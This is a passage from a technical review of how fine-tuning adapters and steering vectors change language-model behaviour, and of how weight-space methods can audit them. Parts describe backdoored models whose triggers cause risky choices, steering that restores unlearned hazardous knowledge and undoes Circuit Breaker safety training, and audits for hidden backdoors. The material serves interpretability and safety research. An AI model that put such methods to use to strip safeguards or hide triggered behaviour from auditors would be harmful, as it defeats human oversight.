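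The directions may represent the trigger more than the behaviour. In full fine-tuning, the backdoors matured at around step 250, but for two of the three trigger types the program already flagged every triggered prompt at step 100. This early warning is useful, but it weakens the claim that the directions represent the harmful compliance itself.

Steering provides more direct evidence about behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan removed the stream's component along each flagged direction while running Zephyr-RMU, a model trained to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. Its score on the biology questions rose from 31.2% to 56.2%, compared with 63.7% before the unlearning, so steering recovered about 77% of the loss. This required looser settings with a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, and with the ordinary settings the score reached only 39.7%. Steering also undid much of the safety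 training of another model, Circuit Breaker, when they combined it with a compliant opening line. Steering failed on a third model, trained to forget the Harry Potter books, which still gave false answers about them.

When used to detect questions about unlearned material, WeightWatch flagged 91% of conversations on the Harry Potter model and 95% on Circuit Breaker, but only 36% on Zephyr-RMU. Steering could still change Zephyr-RMU substantially.

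Zhong and Raghunathan also tried open-ended auditing, where nobody specifies the behaviour in advance. They ran a million conversations through the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and collected those with the most extreme cosines for each direction. A language model then described what ten of them had in common. The descriptions mentioned emoji 26 times for Qwen's directions, once for OLMo's and twice for Llama's. On 50 suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in 50% of replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The model with the highest count therefore used emoji most often, but the counts did not predict the difference between OLMo and Llama.

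OLMo's public training data allowed a further check. Political content made up about 2% to 4% of the sampled fine-tuning data, but no direction received a political description. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that data can be present without changing behaviour much, which is plausible, but a method that missed political changes would produce the same result. Finding the directions requires no guess about prompts, but interpreting them does, because the descriptions come from conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that the audit cannot find a backdoor if no conversation contains its trigger.

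### Arithmetic on personality adapters

A different kind of evidence comes from adding and scaling updates whose effects are already known. In *Persona Cartography*, Baines and colleagues (2026) trained ten adapters, each to raise or lower one of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For each adapter, they wrote a short constitution instructing the model to be high or low in one trait and not to vary on the others. A teacher model generated pairs of replies, one that fitted the constitution and one that didn't, and they trained the adapter to favor the first. They then trained it on the model's own reflections and conversations in character.

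Baines and colleagues tested six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and evaluated Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct most fully. Another language model judged the text that the adapted models wrote, and multiple-choice questionnaires measured how the models described themselves. Each of the ten adapters changed its own trait more than the other traits. Multiplying an adapter's ΔW by a larger number generally strengthened the trait. Multiplying it by −1 reversed the effect, so the inverted neuroticism amplifier behaved much like the neuroticism suppressor. When they added the updates of a conscientiousness suppressor and an extraversion amplifier, each of those two traits ended up close to the level its own adapter had produced alone. The effects on the other three traits were harder to predict.

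With five adapters combined on the Llama model, however, exam scores became much more likely to fall once the scales summed to more than about 2. Changing one trait also affected others. Baines and colleagues trained a control adapter with a constitution instructing the model not to vary on any trait, yet it had almost as large an effect as the agreeableness amplifier on how often the model apologised after a user wrongly corrected it.

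These results matter because the first-order approximation predicts them. If the updates are small enough, the judged score changes by approximately

t₁β₁ + t₂β₂,

where t₁ and t₂ are the scales of two adapters and β₁ and β₂ are their separate effects at scale 1. Doubling an update then doubles its effect, changing its sign reverses the effect, and adding updates adds their effects. If behaviour follows these rules, ten measurements are enough to predict any mixture of the ten adapters without running it. This would be a lawful relation between weights and behaviour.

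But somebody first has to measure each β by running the model. The arithmetic can't be used to predict the effect of an unfamiliar adapter, and it would work equally well if nobody could interpret any direction in ΔW. Finding that an effect increases steadily with scale is also a weaker result than finding that it increases proportionally.

The project behind the wiki on 134 personality adapters tried to reproduce the single-trait result on Qwen3.5-4B. *OCEAN dials replication (spider plots)* (2026), a wiki page that has not been peer reviewed, describes four ways of constructing ten "dials", one to raise and one to lower each trait. With the four methods, the intended trait moved most, and in the right direction, for 8, 7, 8 and 8 of the ten dials respectively. In one method, the project averaged the adapters for words at the high end of a trait, subtracted the average for words at the low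 end, and added the result to the model at a scale of +2 or −2. The table gives the shift in the intended trait as a percentage of the room left on the judge's seven-point scale.

| Trait | Scale +2 | Scale −2 | Other traits that fell at both scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | +50 | −26 | 4 of 4 |
| Agreeableness | +71 | −54 | 2 of 4 |
| Conscientiousness | +58 | −73 | 1 of 4 |
| Emotional stability | +25 | −57 | 3 of 4 |
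| Intellect | +74 | −50 | 4 of 4 |

Subtracting the update instead of adding it reversed the effects on the intended traits, as the first-order approximation predicts, but mostly did not reverse the side effects. In 14 of 20 cases, the score for another trait fell either way. Second-order terms could explain this because they depend on the square of the scale and so keep their sign. General damage to the text could also lower scores in both directions. Some of the falls are small enough to be noise, since the project tested each adapter on only 24 prompts.

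Raising emotional stability failed in all four constructions because some other trait always moved more. The result for conscientiousness depended on how the project built the dial. The upward shift was about zero when averaged over ten adapters for single adjectives, but one adapter trained on Baines and colleagues' constitution for conscientiousness produced a shift of +35 from the same base model.

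The two projects disagree about whether the effects of adapters add. Baines and colleagues call the combination of adapters approximately additive, while the other project's summary, *Personality in weight space*, reports a combined effect about half the size predicted. The projects used different models, adapters and judges, and a length limit cut off about 59% of the second project's responses mid-sentence, so neither result settles whether the effects add. Both projects give more support to predictions about a single adapter's intended trait than to predictions about mixtures and side effects.

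### Faces from weights

The clearest examples of readable weights come from image generators. Dravid and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*, trained more than 60,000 rank-1 adapters for one model, each to draw a particular person's face, and found a subspace of the weights in which they could edit faces and create new ones. Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapters as Data*, used 8,192 of these adapters. They fitted a linear direction in the raw weights to a label such as "bald", and moving an adapter along it made the person's hairline recede to baldness while the rest of the face stayed much the same. They made their other edits through a compressed representation of the weights, and these worked less well when the direction was worse at ranking held-out adapters by the label. Edits for sex and eyeglasses were clean, but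 one for an oval face barely showed. The ranking scores may be too favourable, because the full collection of 64,974 adapters covers only 9,256 people, and adapters for the same person could appear in both the training and test sets. More importantly, every adapter here does the same job on the same frozen model, and researchers can see the result by generating one picture with a fixed prompt and random seed. A language adapter may have no effect on one prompt and a large effect on the next, so no single output shows what it does. Researchers also rarely have thousands of language adapters with matching labels.

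### Beyond one population of adapters

The main objection to this view is that most of the evidence for it comes from adapters trained in the same way. *Fine-Tuned Multi-Agent Framework for Detecting OCEAN in Life Narratives* (2026), for instance, found that personality adapters for different traits separate clearly in a two-dimensional PCA plot of their weights. But adapters trained on different data should have different weights, and the plot does not show that one could identify an adapter's trait from it if the adapter had a different rank, training method or base model.

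Baines and colleagues' results partly support the objection. In their main method, the amplifier and suppressor of each trait lay on opposite sides of the unmodified model along the leading principal components. This pattern disappeared in versions of the method where the teacher did not write both replies in each pair, so it depended on how they built the training data and not only on the trait. Another component separated the unmodified model from all ten adapters. They hoped that moving the adapters along it would remove a side effect of the training method, but it removed the adapters' traits instead.

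A fixed map can fail even when adapters are retrained with only a different random seed. *Weight-space geometry* reports that retrained adapters on Qwen3.5-4B kept the same arrangement relative to each other but not the same coordinates. A direction learned from one set of adapters may therefore mean nothing in another, even if both sets have the same internal structure. In *The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B*, the adapters' weights were no more informative about the traits than an embedding of the training text, so the structure might also come directly from the data.

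The objection is weaker against WeightWatch, which learns nothing from other adapters. It computes a new SVD for each model, and it worked, though unevenly, on LoRA, full fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and several kinds of unlearning. It can handle this range because it runs each new model on tens of thousands of conversations. An auditor who had only the weights of a 32-layer model would have 1,280 directions, sorted by singular value within each matrix, but could not tell that the one to watch was the twelfth in layer 4.

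## The view that an adapter is mostly a constant push

An auditor who reads an adapter's weights directly finds more directions than anyone can interpret. Some researchers think one vector per layer would be enough. In their view, an adapter adds nearly the same vector whatever the input, and this vector activates knowledge or behaviour that the base model already has. The shared component ΔWμ, the adapter's output for the mean input μ, would then account for most of the adapter's effect, so researchers should study that vector instead of the full matrix ΔW.

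The idea is plausible because fine-tuning is much shorter than pretraining. For example, a few dozen French answers can't teach a model French. But if the model learned French in pretraining, the adapter only has to make it answer in French, and that change is the same for every prompt.

However, even the smallest adapter's output varies with its input. If B has one column b and A has one row a, the output is s(a·z)b, which always lies along b but can change in length and sign. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) therefore describes a rank-1 LoRA as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight. In that study of image generators, a LoRA of the same size had no detectable advantage over fixed vectors. The direction of the fixed vectors mattered a great deal, since they raised an automatic score of image preference by 1.4 points, while random vectors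 of the same length lowered it by 4.7.

### Single-layer adapters on Gemma 3 12B

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) came to this view in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, while studying how fine-tuned models draw conclusions that are not stated in their training data. In one task, the model trains on distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities, then has to identify the real city. In another, it learns to predict the outputs of a Python function with a meaningless name, then has to describe the function. In a third, it learns always to choose the risky option, or always the safe one, then has to describe its own attitude to risk.

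The researchers trained rank-64 adapters on the MLP blocks of Gemma 3 12B. Some adapters changed all three MLP matrices in every layer, and others changed only the down matrix of a single layer. On each of these tasks, the single-layer adapter at the best layer did at least as well as the larger adapters. On the city and function tests, the larger adapters failed almost completely, probably because they overfitted the training data.

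Wang and colleagues then computed what each single-layer adapter added at 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all of the 780 pairs of added vectors had a cosine with an absolute value close to one. These rank-64 adapters could write in 64 directions but mostly used one. The result doesn't show whether they added the same amount at each token, because a rank-1 adapter would have an absolute cosine of exactly one on every pair even if the size and sign of its push varied.

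To test this, the researchers extracted a fixed vector from each adapter. Its direction was either the main direction of the vectors the adapter added (the first principal component) or the average of their directions, and its length was the adapter's average push along that direction. On the function task, the extracted vectors matched the adapters in early layers but gave more variable results and generalised less well.

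Wang and colleagues also trained steering vectors directly, without an adapter, and these did as well as the adapters or better on the three tasks. For cities and functions, however, they added the vector only at the tokens of the code name. The vector was constant, but the researchers chose where to apply it, whereas an adapter's read directions have to determine where it acts.

An obvious vector for making "City 12345" mean London is the model's activations for "London" minus its activations for the code name. Steering with this difference worked well in early layers, but the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with it. Vectors trained from different random seeds also had low cosine similarity with each other. Several quite different vectors can therefore serve the same purpose, so low cosine similarity between two adapters' vectors doesn't show that the adapters do different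 things.

### How a constant vector can produce conditional behaviour

A constant vector can be enough for a backdoor, even though the model has to behave differently when the trigger is present. Wang and colleagues trained a model to choose risky options after a trigger and safe ones otherwise. With a single vector added at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, the model chose correctly on almost every new example. It failed the harder test of reporting that it had a backdoor, but so did the model with a LoRA adapter.

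The proposed explanation is that the vector changes the last token's query so that it matches the trigger token's key. Suppose the last token attends equally to 20 tokens, with a weight of 0.05 each. If the vector raises the trigger token's score by 5, that token's weight rises to about 0.89, and the head copies the content of the trigger's value vector. If the prompt has no trigger, no key matches the new query, and the attention pattern hardly changes. In this explanation, the base model's attention makes the effect depend on the trigger, and the vector only turns this dependence on.

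Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the steered model's last-token queries with the unsteered model's. When they did this in all layers, the backdoor stopped working. They call the evidence preliminary, but it is enough to show that conditional behaviour doesn't rule out a constant push.

### The shared component in 18 models

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, tested the view on a much larger scale. They trained rank-8 adapters on every linear matrix of 18 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. Of their 26 benchmarks, 17 are tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as multiple-choice science questions and sorting news articles by topic, and nine are behaviours. Four of the behaviours are traits (answering in French, in bullet points, as a pirate or as a grumpy critic), three are transformations such as copying the input,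 and two are maps. One map is a cipher for the first letter of the input, and the other is a table that assigns an arbitrary word to each first letter. The base model cannot have already learned either map.

For each adapter, they measured the activation shift at the last token of the input, just before the model answers. On the tasks, the shifts for individual inputs had an average cosine of 0.91 with the shared component, which accounted for 83% of their average squared length. On the behaviours, the figures were 0.84 and 71%. The adapters' own outputs were more uniform, and the shared component accounted for 89% on both kinds of benchmark. On the tasks, this share was above 99% in the first tenth of the layers and fell to between 84% and 92% in the last tenth. Full fine-tuning on the tasks produced shifts about as uniform as LoRA's, with a cosine of 0.90 and a share of 81%.

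Gröger and colleagues then either replaced the adapter's output with the constant ΔWμ or subtracted ΔWμ from it, at every adapted matrix and token position. They estimated μ from the last tokens of prompts that were not used to train the adapter. The table shows how much of each adapter's improvement over the base model remained.

| Benchmarks | Only the shared component | Shared component removed |
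|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | 85% | 61% |
| 4 traits | 88% | 33% |
| 3 transformations | 92% | 57% |
| Cipher | 84% | 33% |
| Lookup table | 64% | 19% |

The transformations are the most surprising case because the right answer is different for every input. But the base model can already copy text or find a last word, so the adapter only has to select the operation. The lookup table, which the model must learn from scratch, depends most on the input-specific component. With only the shared component, results on the tasks range from 66% on a sentence-completion benchmark (HellaSwag) to 99% on classifying encyclopedia articles.

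The adapters had most of their effect while the models processed the prompt. In a separate test on six behaviours and tasks with written answers, adapters active only during the prompt kept 83% of their gain, compared with 12% for adapters active only during the answer.

### A constant trained from scratch

If a constant is enough, it should be possible to train one directly. Gröger and colleagues' shift adapter learns one vector per layer and adds it to the residual stream after that layer at every token position. Across the 17 tasks and 18 models, it averaged 0.746 accuracy, compared with 0.745 for rank-8 LoRA and 0.620 for the base models. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it has about 40,000 parameters, while the LoRA has 9.2 million. The two methods also corrected mostly the same mistakes. Of the base model's mistakes that one method corrected, the other also corrected 82%, compared with 51% if they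 had corrected mistakes at random. Two LoRA runs with different seeds agreed to the same extent.

Accuracy hardly depended on the adapter's capacity, since raising LoRA's rank from 1 to 64 changed the average by only about 0.003. The tie therefore shows that a vector is enough for these tasks, but not what a matrix could do beyond a vector. In a test with 500 concepts on Gemma-2-2B, where a language model judged the text on a scale from 0 to 2, LoRA scored slightly higher, with 0.914 against 0.867.

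The comparison with full fine-tuning is harder to interpret. Full fine-tuning reached only 0.718, nearly three points below the shift adapter, whereas Adila and colleagues trained edits that could depend on the input and came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning on average. Different benchmarks or training settings may explain the difference. Gröger and colleagues chose a learning rate for every combination of model, task and method, and the best rates for the shift adapter differed by a factor of up to 1,000, so a less thorough search could easily make one method look worse than another.

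Training the vector mattered more than its simplicity. On the nine behaviours, the shift adapter scored 0.68 on average. The best vector extracted from activations by standard steering methods scored 0.17, even though the researchers picked the best of six variants for each run. Part of this gap could come from how some traits were scored, since the scoring rewards overlap with the answers the shift adapter learned to reproduce. But a large gap remained in the test with 500 concepts, where the best extracted vectors scored 0.207. So the poor results of many steering vectors are weak evidence against the constant-push view, because a better vector may exist.

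### How much of the uniformity comes from the inputs

Any matrix will give similar outputs if its inputs are similar, so a cosine of 0.91 between individual shifts and their average does not by itself show that training found one direction. Suppose the mean input has a length of 5, and each input differs from the mean by a perpendicular vector of length 2. Every input then has a cosine of about 0.93 with the mean, and a matrix with random entries will roughly preserve this similarity.

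As a control, Gröger and colleagues gave an adapter random weights and measured its shifts without training it. On the tasks, these shifts had a cosine of 0.84 with their own average, compared with 0.91 for the trained adapters, so training is not needed to explain most of the uniformity there. On the behaviours the gap was wider, with 0.66 for the random adapter and 0.84 for the trained ones, so training probably did make those shifts more uniform. Measuring at the last token may also raise the figures, because prompts in the same format often end with the same few tokens. Wang and colleagues did not report such a control, but they used two unrelated passages, which makes similar inputs a less likely explanation for their result.

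The agreement between separately trained adapters is stronger evidence. On the tasks, the shared component of LoRA's shift had an average cosine of 0.64 with the shift adapter's vector. The random adapter received the same inputs, but its shared component had a cosine of only 0.06 with that vector. On the behaviours, the cosines were 0.53 and 0.07. A large mean input can align an adapter's shifts with each other, but not with a separately trained vector.

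The agreement is only partial, since a cosine of 0.64 means that the shift adapter's direction accounts for about 40% of the squared length of LoRA's shared component. Both adapters learned from the same examples, so they would likely agree somewhat even if LoRA's gain also depended on other things.

### Enough, but often not necessary

On the tasks, the two interventions kept 85% and 61% of the gain, which adds up to more than 100%, so the components must be partly redundant. This can happen when the score depends only on which answer the model ranks highest, because if either component can lift the right answer to the top, removing the other doesn't change the score. A constant is enough for most of the improvement, since it kept 85% of the gain, but the trained adapter may not rely on it.

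How much of the gain remains after removing the constant also depends on the method. Subtracting the last-token constant at every position can do harm at earlier tokens, where the adapter's average output may be quite different. When Gröger and colleagues estimated separate averages for the last token and the earlier ones, and subtracted each only at its own positions, the adapters kept 84% of their gain. When they removed everything the adapter added along the shared direction, the adapters kept 75%. The input-specific component alone can therefore do about as well on the tasks as the shared one.

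The necessity claim has better support on the traits and maps, where the standard removal left 19% to 33%. Gröger and colleagues checked the result for French with a program that identifies languages. In the median run, adapters kept 99% of their gain in answers written in French with only the shared component, and 16% without it.

A component's size is also an unreliable guide to its importance. The researchers trained updates without the low-rank constraint, and these had a median stable rank of 47. The shared component made up 95% of the squared length of their outputs, compared with 90% for LoRA, but kept only 69% of the gain on traits, compared with 87% for LoRA. The most extreme case was SmolLM2-1.7B, where the shared component made up 98% of the squared length but kept 2% of the gain on traits and transformations. The rest of the output, with 2% of the squared length, kept 54% of the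 gain.

### What the base model has to contain

The claim that the vector calls up an existing ability is separate from the claim that it is constant. Gröger and colleagues tested the first claim on published checkpoints from throughout the training of the language model OLMo-2-7B. They tried to make each checkpoint answer in 42 languages with non-Latin scripts, such as Thai and Bengali.

After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA adapters produced 40 to 42 of the scripts, but shift adapters produced only 7 or 8. LoRA's shared component and the rest of the adapter each produced none on their own, so the adapter needed both. After 105 billion tokens, the shared component alone produced 37 to 40 scripts, and shift adapters produced 38 to 41. A constant was enough only after longer pretraining. The early result shows that a LoRA adapter can do something quite different from a constant push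 when the base model lacks the ability.

In another experiment, they trained shift adapters to apply six rules to lists of made-up words, and checked whether a simple linear classifier could read the correct answer from the unadapted model's activations. For the first letter and two rules based on the number of words, the classifier and the shift adapter both succeeded, with accuracies between 0.70 and 1.00. For the number of letters, the number of vowels and random labels, both stayed near chance (one third). On the vowel rule, rank-64 LoRA reached 0.55 and 0.52 in the two models they tested it on, against 0.37 and 0.36 for the shift adapter. The correlation between classifier and shift adapter was 0.98, but nearly all cases were either clear successes or clear failures, so it is weak evidence about cases in between.

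A constant can also store a limited amount of new information. Shift adapters learned about 200 entries of an arbitrary table and did worse on larger tables, while a rank-1 LoRA answered 95% of a 500-entry table. So even if a constant can produce a behaviour, the base model may not have had it already. A better test is whether the constant works on inputs unlike those in training. Shift adapters trained on 8 of the 26 letters in the lookup table answered 28% of prompts for those letters and 0.1% for the others. When trained on 8 examples of a trait, they got 59% of the improvement that 80 examples gave, measured entirely on new prompts.

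Gröger and colleagues also separated the stored table from the ability to use it. They averaged 24 shift adapters, each trained on a different table, and added the average to the model. In 98% of its answers, the model then responded as if it were looking up a word, but the word was made up.

### How exact the vector has to be

If a vector worked only at one precise length and direction, small errors in computing it from the weights would stop it from working. Gröger and colleagues tested this by rescaling and rotating trained shift adapters on the nine behaviours. The adapters kept at least 90% of their gain at 0.80 to 1.34 times their original length, and at least half at 0.61 to 1.86 times. At four times the original length, the gain on the traits disappeared. The adapters also kept 90% of the gain when rotated by up to 34° towards a random direction, and half at up to 50°. Rotating them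 towards the vector for another trait halved the gain at only 26°.

The length of the vector's component along the trained direction explains most of these limits. On the traits, the gain halved at 44° for a vector of the original length and at 70° for one twice as long. In both cases, this component was about 0.7 times the original length (cos 44° ≈ 0.72 and 2 cos 70° ≈ 0.68). An error in direction therefore matters less for a longer vector.

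Vectors trained from different seeds are a partial exception. In one model they had a cosine of only 0.13, yet moving in a straight line from one to the other caused almost no loss. If two such vectors have equal length, their midpoint has only about 0.57 of that length along either one, which by the rule above should more than halve the gain. The second vector must therefore contribute something useful that a random direction would not. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that vectors from different seeds have low cosines, and it suggests that a whole region of vectors can produce each behaviour.

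Examples in the prompt can change early activations differently from a LoRA adapter yet produce similar shifts in later layers. When Gröger and colleagues put four worked examples before a question, the average change in the activations was almost perpendicular to the vectors that LoRA added. On the transformations, that average change alone kept 46% of the gain from the examples, compared with 89% for the shared component of LoRA adapters trained in the same runs. But on four of the tasks, the cosine between the full shifts from the two methods rose from about zero in the first layers to 0.74 in the last.

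### What the weights would then predict

On this view, an auditor could predict much of an adapter's effect from ΔW and μ, the mean input to each adapted matrix. The mean is easy to estimate. In three models, the vector computed from 10 prompts had an average cosine of 0.988 with the one computed from 200. The auditor could reuse the base model's means for every adapter if the adapters didn't change the inputs to later matrices too much.

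The choice of token position still matters. When Gröger and colleagues averaged the inputs over the whole prompt, the resulting constant kept 70% of the gain on the tasks and 55% on the traits, compared with 85% and 87% when they used only the last token. The adapter was the same in both cases, so they could not have told from its weights alone which vector to use.

Kunda and colleagues prove that the average of a set of first-order shifts is the fixed vector that approximates them with the smallest mean squared error. The remaining error comes from variation between inputs, which no fixed vector can remove. Their steering vectors reproduced less of the adapters' behaviour than Gröger and colleagues' constants did, possibly because the steering vectors acted at only one layer, while the constants acted at every adapted matrix.

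Quite different weights can also have related effects. Gröger and colleagues added random noise to all the weights of each of 18 models, 300 times at each of several strengths, and found versions of 12 models that had become better at school mathematics problems. The activation shifts of these versions had a median cosine of 0.23 with those of a shift adapter trained on the same problems. Random noise should have a weight cosine very close to zero with any trained update, so comparing the weights would not have revealed the resemblance.

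An auditor who has the vector may still not know what it means. Wang and colleagues compared their extracted vectors with the directions that make the model more likely to produce particular tokens. For the adapter that favoured safe choices, the closest matches included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages. For the adapter that had learned that a code name stood for Tokyo, the closest matches were unrelated word fragments, even though the adapter had some success in naming the city. To find out what such a vector does, the auditor would have to add it to the model and read what the model writes.

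## The view that weight updates do what no fixed vector can

A steering vector adds the same vector to the activations for every prompt. A weight update adds ΔWz, which depends on the input z, and an update to an attention matrix can also change which tokens a head copies from. Some researchers therefore think that reducing an adapter to one residual-stream direction loses part of what it learned. Adila and colleagues' proof that fine-tuning and linear steering can express different functions supports this view, but it doesn't show how much trained adapters use the extra freedom.

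Kunda and colleagues show that the loss for first-order shifts, measured as the average squared distance between the individual shifts and their mean, is at most L²Q²/2. Here L is the greatest distance between any two residual-stream vectors in the sample, and Q is an upper bound on how fast the shift changes as the residual-stream vector changes. A fixed vector is a good substitute if L or Q is small enough. Q may be large in attention, where a small change in the context can alter what a head copies.

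### Writing and routing in linear attention

*Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, makes the view precise for linear attention, which uses the query–key dot products directly as weights and omits softmax, the function standard attention uses to make the weights positive and sum to one. The paper proves that a rank-one update to the value or output matrix moves the residual stream along one fixed direction, whatever the data. A rank-one update to the query or key matrix moves it in a direction that depends on the context.

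A short calculation shows why. Let xⱼ be the vector that a head reads at position j, and let qⱼ, kⱼ and vⱼ be the query, key and value it computes there. At position i, a head with output matrix W_O writes

W_O Σⱼ (qᵢ·kⱼ) vⱼ,

where the sum runs over position i and all earlier ones. A rank-one update baᵀ has one read direction a and one write direction b. If it updates the value matrix, each vⱼ changes by (a·xⱼ)b, and the head's output changes by

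[Σⱼ (qᵢ·kⱼ)(a·xⱼ)] W_O b.

The bracket is a single number. It varies with the text, but the direction W_O b does not. If the same kind of update goes into the query matrix, qᵢ changes by (a·xᵢ)b, and the output changes by

(a·xᵢ) W_O Σⱼ (b·kⱼ) vⱼ.

The direction now contains a sum over the value vectors of whatever tokens are in the prompt. The results for the other two matrices follow in the same way.

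| Updated matrix | Direction of the shift | Amount along that direction |
|---|---|---|
| Output | b | a · Σⱼ (qᵢ·kⱼ) vⱼ |
| Value | W_O b | Σⱼ (qᵢ·kⱼ)(a·xⱼ) |
| Query | W_O Σⱼ (b·kⱼ) vⱼ | a·xᵢ |
| Key | W_O Σⱼ (a·xⱼ) vⱼ | b·qᵢ |

For example, let W_O be the identity. Each of two prompts has one token whose key has a dot product of 1 with b, and all other keys are perpendicular to b. That token's value is (1, 0) in the first prompt and (0, 1) in the second. If a·xᵢ is 2 in both, the query update adds (2, 0) in the first prompt and (0, 2) in the second. The best fixed vector is the average, (1, 1), which leaves an error with half the squared length of each shift. A value update could only add multiples of the same vector in both prompts.

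Even when all the shifts lie along one line, the variation in their size seems to matter in practice. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) imitates the effect of a prompt by adding a single direction with a strength computed from each token's activations. This method worked better than existing steering methods, but it fell short of prompting on IFEval, a benchmark of detailed instructions, where one direction was not enough.

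Query and key updates can also resemble a fixed vector. A query update shifts the output along W_O W_V S W_Kᵀ b, where S is the sum of xⱼxⱼᵀ over the context. *Learning without training* (2025) also uses the fact that linear attention compresses a passage of context into one matrix, the sum of vⱼkⱼᵀ. If a large mean dominates the inputs, S is nearly the same in every prompt up to scale, and the shifts all lie close to one line. An auditor with only the weights could tell that a value update's shifts share a direction, but would need text to find out whether a query update's shifts do.

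In the workshop paper's experiments, value and output updates produced exactly rank-one shifts. The algebra requires this, so the result confirms the set-up but is not independent evidence. Query and key updates spread their shifts over more directions and needed larger weight changes to affect behaviour comparably. Training all the attention matrices together and then replaying the components of the update showed that query and key routing made a meaningful contribution, and that its effect did not add linearly to the effect of the value and output changes.

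The last result follows because a head multiplies attention weights by values. Suppose a head gives some token an attention weight of 0.1, and the token's value has no component along a direction u. A value update that gives the value a component of 1 along u adds 0.1u to the output. A query update that raises the attention weight to 0.9 adds nothing along u by itself. Together the updates add 0.9u, but measuring them separately and adding the results would predict 0.1u.

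### What softmax and depth change

With softmax, the value and output results still hold for a single head, since neither matrix affects that head's attention weights. But a model usually stores the value matrices of all its heads as one matrix, and an adapter updates them together. The write direction b then has a separate part for each head. The heads weight the tokens differently, so a rank-one value update can shift the stream in as many directions as there are heads. The output result still holds with multiple heads, because every shift from a rank-one output update lies along b.

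For queries and keys, softmax makes the tokens compete. Let pᵢⱼ be the attention weight on token j, k̄ the weighted average of the keys, and d the length of a key. To first order, a query update changes the output by

(a·xᵢ)/√d · W_O Σⱼ pᵢⱼ [b·(kⱼ − k̄)] vⱼ.

A token gains attention weight only if its key matches b better than the average key does. If all tokens have the same value vector, the output doesn't change, whereas in linear attention it could grow or shrink. If a head divides its attention between the values (1, 0) and (0, 1), its output can only move along the segment between them, however large the query update is.

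Fixed vectors can redirect attention too. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) argues that a main reason steering damages reasoning and retrieval is that it draws attention away from tokens the model needs. Adding a vector r to a head's input at every position changes the score of token j to (qᵢ + W_Q r)·(kⱼ + W_K r). Two of the three new terms are the same for every j, so they cancel in the softmax. Only the third, (W_Q r)·kⱼ, can change the attention weights, as an appendix to the paper proves. A fixed vector therefore acts on attention much as a query update would if a·xᵢ were the same at every position.

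A key update can make a head weight two tokens differently when this vector cannot. A head's keys have far fewer dimensions than the vectors in the residual stream, so they omit most features of a token. If two tokens have identical keys, the head gives them equal weight whatever r is. A key update can give one of them more weight if its read direction a distinguishes them. This difference applies to one head at one layer, and a vector added earlier in the model might still have a similar effect by changing the two tokens' vectors before they reach that head.

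Some useful vectors don't depend on attention. A constant vector added to every token's value passes through softmax attention unchanged, because the attention weights sum to one. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a study of vectors trained to improve reasoning, derives this (ignoring normalisation) and reports that a vector worked equally well whether it was added before or after an attention block.

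The distinction between weight updates and fixed vectors is even less clear across multiple layers. Later layers multiply a shift by a Jacobian that varies with the text, so shifts that start on one line need not stay on it. A fixed vector can also change the queries of later layers, which is how Wang and colleagues explained their backdoor vector. The theorem describes the output of one attention block and doesn't extend to the activation shift at the end of the model.

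### MetaSteer: adapters on all four attention matrices

*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) builds a steering method around this dependence on context. It trains low-rank adapters on the query, key, value and output matrices of every layer, using pairs of preferred and rejected responses for many concepts. The model receives an instruction and a concept to express, and the same adapters handle concepts outside the training data. The update to each matrix still has only r write directions, but attention and later layers can turn its output into a richer set of shifts.

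On AxBench, a benchmark in which models must express a concept while following an instruction, MetaSteer scored between 1.51 and 1.62 out of 2 across six models. Prompting, the best reference method, scored between 0.97 and 1.53. The two methods were nearly tied on a personality benchmark. These results show that one fixed set of weights can produce different behaviour for different concepts, which a single fixed vector could not do if it had to represent each concept itself. But the model already receives the concept as input. The adapter may mainly strengthen the model's tendency to act on that input, and a fixed vector might do some of this too. The AxBench comparison can't settle how much, because its reference method was prompting, not a trained vector.

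Jafari and colleagues also computed, for each of 150 concepts, the cosine between MetaSteer's average activation shift and a steering vector obtained by averaging differences between contrasting examples. The cosines were higher for broad changes, such as switching language or output format, and lower for changes in how a text frames or develops an argument. They take this as a sign that one direction represents changes in framing and argument less well.

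The evidence for that is limited. Averaging removes the input-specific part of each shift before the cosine is computed, so the cosine can't measure how much the shifts vary within a concept. A low value shows only that the two averages differ in direction, and Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that it does not rule out some other fixed direction. A test for dependence on context would compare each shift with the average for its own concept, as Gröger and colleagues did for their adapters.

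### Contrastive weight steering

Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, compared steering in the two spaces directly. To find a weight direction for a trait such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), they first have a model answer simple questions under a system prompt that asks for the trait, and again under one that asks for its opposite. They then fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers, without the system prompts, so that the weights have to produce the behaviour. The weight direction is

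w = θ₊ − θ₋,

where θ₊ and θ₋ are the weights of the two copies. Adding a multiple of w to a model strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

The subtraction removes what the two fine-tunes have in common, such as the format and length of the answers. If one update is C + D and the other is C − D, the difference is 2D. In practice the common part will not be identical in both, so the cancellation is only approximate. Both fine-tunes used LoRA, so w has at most twice the adapters' rank in each matrix.

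Weight steering often generalised further than activation steering. On sycophancy tests that differed from the training questions, activation steering had only a weak effect, while weight steering changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. When models were steered towards an "evil" persona, activation steering generalised less well than weight steering to multiple-choice questions about ethical and unethical actions. If the model reasoned before it answered, activation steering also produced more final answers that contradicted the reasoning.

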